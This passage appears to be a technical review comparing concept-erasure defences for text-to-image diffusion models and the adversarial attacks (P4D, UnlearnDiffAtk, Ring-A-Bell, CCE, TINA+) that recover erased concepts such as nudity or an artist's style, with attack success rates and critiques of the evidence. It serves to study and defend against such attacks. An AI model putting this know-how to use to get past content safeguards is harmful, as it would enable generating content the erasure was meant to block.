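Both sources that tested ESD on Van Gogh's style found that CCE succeeds more often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD, even though ESD uses no inner attack. This is probably because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unedited, so CCE only has to find a vector that the edited encoder turns into a suitable text embedding. Adversarial training may therefore protect a model against one attack while the choice of which weights to edit exposes it to another.

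These figures need some caution. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* also reports a CCE success rate of 95.50% against RACE for Van Gogh, compared with 65.50% against the unedited model. Erasing a style should not normally make it easier to recover, so the test may be noisy.

### Does a shared loss explain the result for P4D?

P4D succeeds against AdvUnlearn in 19.72% of nudity tests, slightly less often than UnlearnDiffAtk at 21.13%. Zhang and colleagues say they expected this, because P4D uses the same attack loss as AdvUnlearn's training. They chose UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test because the model had not been trained against it.

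The gap is two prompts out of 142, too small to need an explanation. P4D also does worse than UnlearnDiffAtk against models that never trained on its loss. Its success rate is 75.35% against UCE and 71.27% against ESD, compared with 79.58% and 73.24% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

RACE and S-GRACE train on the denoising loss, which UnlearnDiffAtk also uses, so the same argument predicts that P4D should beat UnlearnDiffAtk against them. In Yin and colleagues' results, it does so for nudity, by two points against each method. But for violence and illegal activity, P4D also beats UnlearnDiffAtk by four to five points against plain ESD. Which attack does better seems to depend more on the concept than on the training loss.

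The two losses have the same gradient under ideal conditions, so there is also little theoretical reason to expect a difference. UnlearnDiffAtk is also more similar to AdvUnlearn's training attack than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because both attacks put their perturbation in front of the prompt.

### What a cross-method table can show

The table shows the nudity results from Yin and colleagues, who provide the broadest common comparison of adversarial erasure methods. The average covers the first four tests, and the last column gives CCE.

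| Method | Weights edited | Plain prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Average | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 7.75% | 19.72% | 16.90% | 21.13% | 16.38% | 57.75% |
| RACE | Denoiser | 5.00% | 49.00% | 19.72% | 47.00% | 30.18% | 71.13% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 15.49% | 64.79% | 13.38% | 65.49% | 39.79% | – |
| Receler | Adapters in denoiser | 26.76% | 31.20% | 1.10% | 42.25% | 25.33% | – |
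| STEREO | Denoiser | 3.52% | 29.58% | 7.75% | 30.99% | 17.96% | 5.63% |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 2.11% | 14.79% | 5.63% | 12.68% | 8.80% | 59.86% |

S-GRACE has by far the lowest average over the four attacks, but the ranking depends on which attacks are included. With CCE as a fifth, STEREO has the lowest average at 15.5%, followed by S-GRACE at 19.0%, AdvUnlearn at 24.7% and RACE at 38.4%. Receler is the most robust of the six against Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use the erased denoiser, but the third least robust against UnlearnDiffAtk, which does.

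Yin and colleagues reran some of these tests and copied other figures from earlier papers. The copied rates for Receler, 31.20% and 1.10%, can't be from the 142 prompts that Yin and colleagues used, so at least those two figures come from a different test.

It is hard to tell which inner attack is best because the methods also differ in the weights they edit, their erasure loss and how they protect other concepts. A lower attack success rate could come from any of these differences.

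The inner attacks in AdvUnlearn and RACE may be about equally useful, even though AdvUnlearn has a much lower attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk. In the version of AdvUnlearn closest to RACE, Zhang and colleagues edited the denoiser and used no retain set. That version's rate was 43.48%, less than four points below RACE's, although the two methods still differ in their starting model and number of updates.

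Experiments that change one part of a method at a time are more reliable than comparisons between methods. In AdvUnlearn's ablations for nudity, cutting the inner attack from 30 steps to one raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by 8 points, and adding the attack vector to the concept's name instead of placing it in front raised it by 24. Editing the denoiser instead of the text encoder raised it by 44 points, and taking the retain prompts from unfiltered ImageNet raised it by 30. When Yin and colleagues used Llama-3 instead of GPT-4 to write S-GRACE's 16 harmless prompts, the rate rose from 12.68% to 23.94%, a larger increase than cutting AdvUnlearn's attack to one step caused. A gap of 10 or 20 points between two published methods is therefore weak evidence about their inner attacks.

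None of these ablations includes CCE, so a change that makes no difference under UnlearnDiffAtk could still matter against an attacker who can load a learned embedding.

### TEA: alignment instead of attack

Three methods from 2026 reportedly achieve strong robustness without repeatedly training the weights against an inner attack. The first, TEA, trains the text encoder on pairs of prompts, such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A discriminator network learns to tell the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The training is adversarial, but the discriminator classifies embeddings and never searches for a prompt.

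*TEA* supports the method with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a prompt about the concept produces an image of it, and $R_s$ the same probability for harmless prompts. Then

$$R_c \le R_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d$$

where $d$ measures how well the best classifier in a given class can separate the two groups of embeddings. If no such classifier can tell them apart, concept prompts are no more dangerous than harmless ones.

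The bound is an average over the prompts in one distribution. An attacker searches for the worst prompt available, which may lie well outside that distribution, so the bound doesn't guarantee robustness to this search, and evidence for robustness has to come from tests.

On three sets of ready-made attack prompts, the average attack success rate was nearly the same against TEA (1.14%) and AdvUnlearn (1.38%). TEA did slightly worse on the P4D prompts, at 2.21% against 1.10%. TEA's images matched ordinary prompts better, with a CLIP score of 30.72 against 29.17, and its training took five seconds.

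These prompts test whether attacks transfer, and an attacker can use them without access to the model. *TEA* also reports the lowest success rates under three attacks that use the model's weights, but those attacks also search for typed prompts. Like AdvUnlearn, TEA leaves the denoiser unchanged, so CCE may well exploit the same weakness.

### PARSE: a search without weight training

PARSE, the method of *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, edits the cross-attention values, the vectors through which the text adds content to the image. It first ranks the vocabulary by how similarly each token steers the denoiser to the target concept. The most similar tokens define a set of directions $E$ to erase, and the rest define a set $R$ to keep. PARSE removes from $E$ anything it shares with $R$, and then projects every value vector $v$ away from what remains:

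$$E \leftarrow \mathrm{orth}\big((I - RR^\top)E\big), \qquad v \leftarrow (I - EE^\top)\,v$$

where $\mathrm{orth}$ turns the columns into an orthonormal set. The kept set contains about 40,000 tokens on average, while the value vectors in a layer span at most 768 dimensions. If $R$ really held a direction for every kept token, it would probably fill the whole space and leave nothing to erase. A working version presumably uses only the main directions.

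PARSE contains an inner search. After the first projection, it runs textual inversion on the edited model for up to five rounds, and adds each new direction to $E$ if enough of it lies outside both sets. It has no outer step that trains the weights by gradient descent. Erasing a concept takes 10.7 minutes on one GPU, after a one-time preparation of about 4.9 hours on eight GPUs.

An ablation, rare in this literature, isolates the effect of this search. The search reduces CCE's success rate in nudity tests from 24.00% to 3.41%, UnlearnDiffAtk's from 27.00% to 5.41%, and Ring-A-Bell's from 20.00% to 2.70%. Training against learned embeddings can therefore also protect against real-token attacks.

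PARSE also relies on its other components. When they were removed, leaving only the search, CCE still succeeded in 62.50% of cases. Most of the figures for the reduced versions are round numbers, unlike those for the full method, so they may come from a different number of prompts. Like STEREO, PARSE searches with textual inversion and does well against CCE, which fits the idea that defences cover attacks similar to the ones in their training.

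### VisualErase and the case against text-based erasure

Xiang and colleagues base their case against erasing concepts through text on TINA+, their text-free attack. For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded 68% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 76% of the time against the unedited model, so AdvUnlearn removed little of the model's underlying ability to draw the style.

Their method, VisualErase, trains on pairs of images. Each pair consists of a picture that shows the concept and an edited version without it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic rendering of the same scene. Let $z^{src}$ and $z^{ref}$ be the latents of the two pictures. After adding noise $n$ to the first latent, the model learns to predict

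$$\frac{z_t^{src} - a_t z^{ref}}{s_t} = n + \frac{a_t}{s_t}\left(z^{src} - z^{ref}\right)$$

This target treats the difference between the pictures as additional noise, so subtracting it takes the model from the noisy painting to the rendering without Van Gogh's style. VisualErase trains the model to make this prediction with both the prompt and an empty prompt, so the erasure also applies when no text names the concept.

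For Van Gogh's style, the attack success rate was 0% under all seven attacks, including CCE and TINA+. FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. Across all three kinds of concept in the study, the highest success rate was 8%, for a celebrity's face.

The strongest evidence for VisualErase is that it also stopped the six text-based attacks without training on any of them. But if each attack used 50 prompts, as seems likely from most of the figures, an attack that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. VisualErase also learns from pictures of the concept, the kind of data CCE relies on, so it may be better prepared for that attack than its lack of an adversarial search suggests.

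### Access outside the prompt

Defenders of prompt-based training can reply that an inner attack on text was meant to cover only what a user can write or, at most, load as an embedding. TINA+ requires direct access to the denoiser, which a hosted service with a text box doesn't offer. For such a service, AdvUnlearn's low rates under attacks with typed prompts matter much more than its result under TINA+.

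The reply is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, where text is only one of several routes to the concept. Services that let users upload pictures for editing may lie somewhere in between, because the picture is a second input that the prompt defence does not cover.

VisualErase covers more of what an attacker with the weights can do, but such an attacker can also retrain the model on images of the erased concept. None of the seven attacks does this, and *TEA* calls robustness to relearning an open problem.
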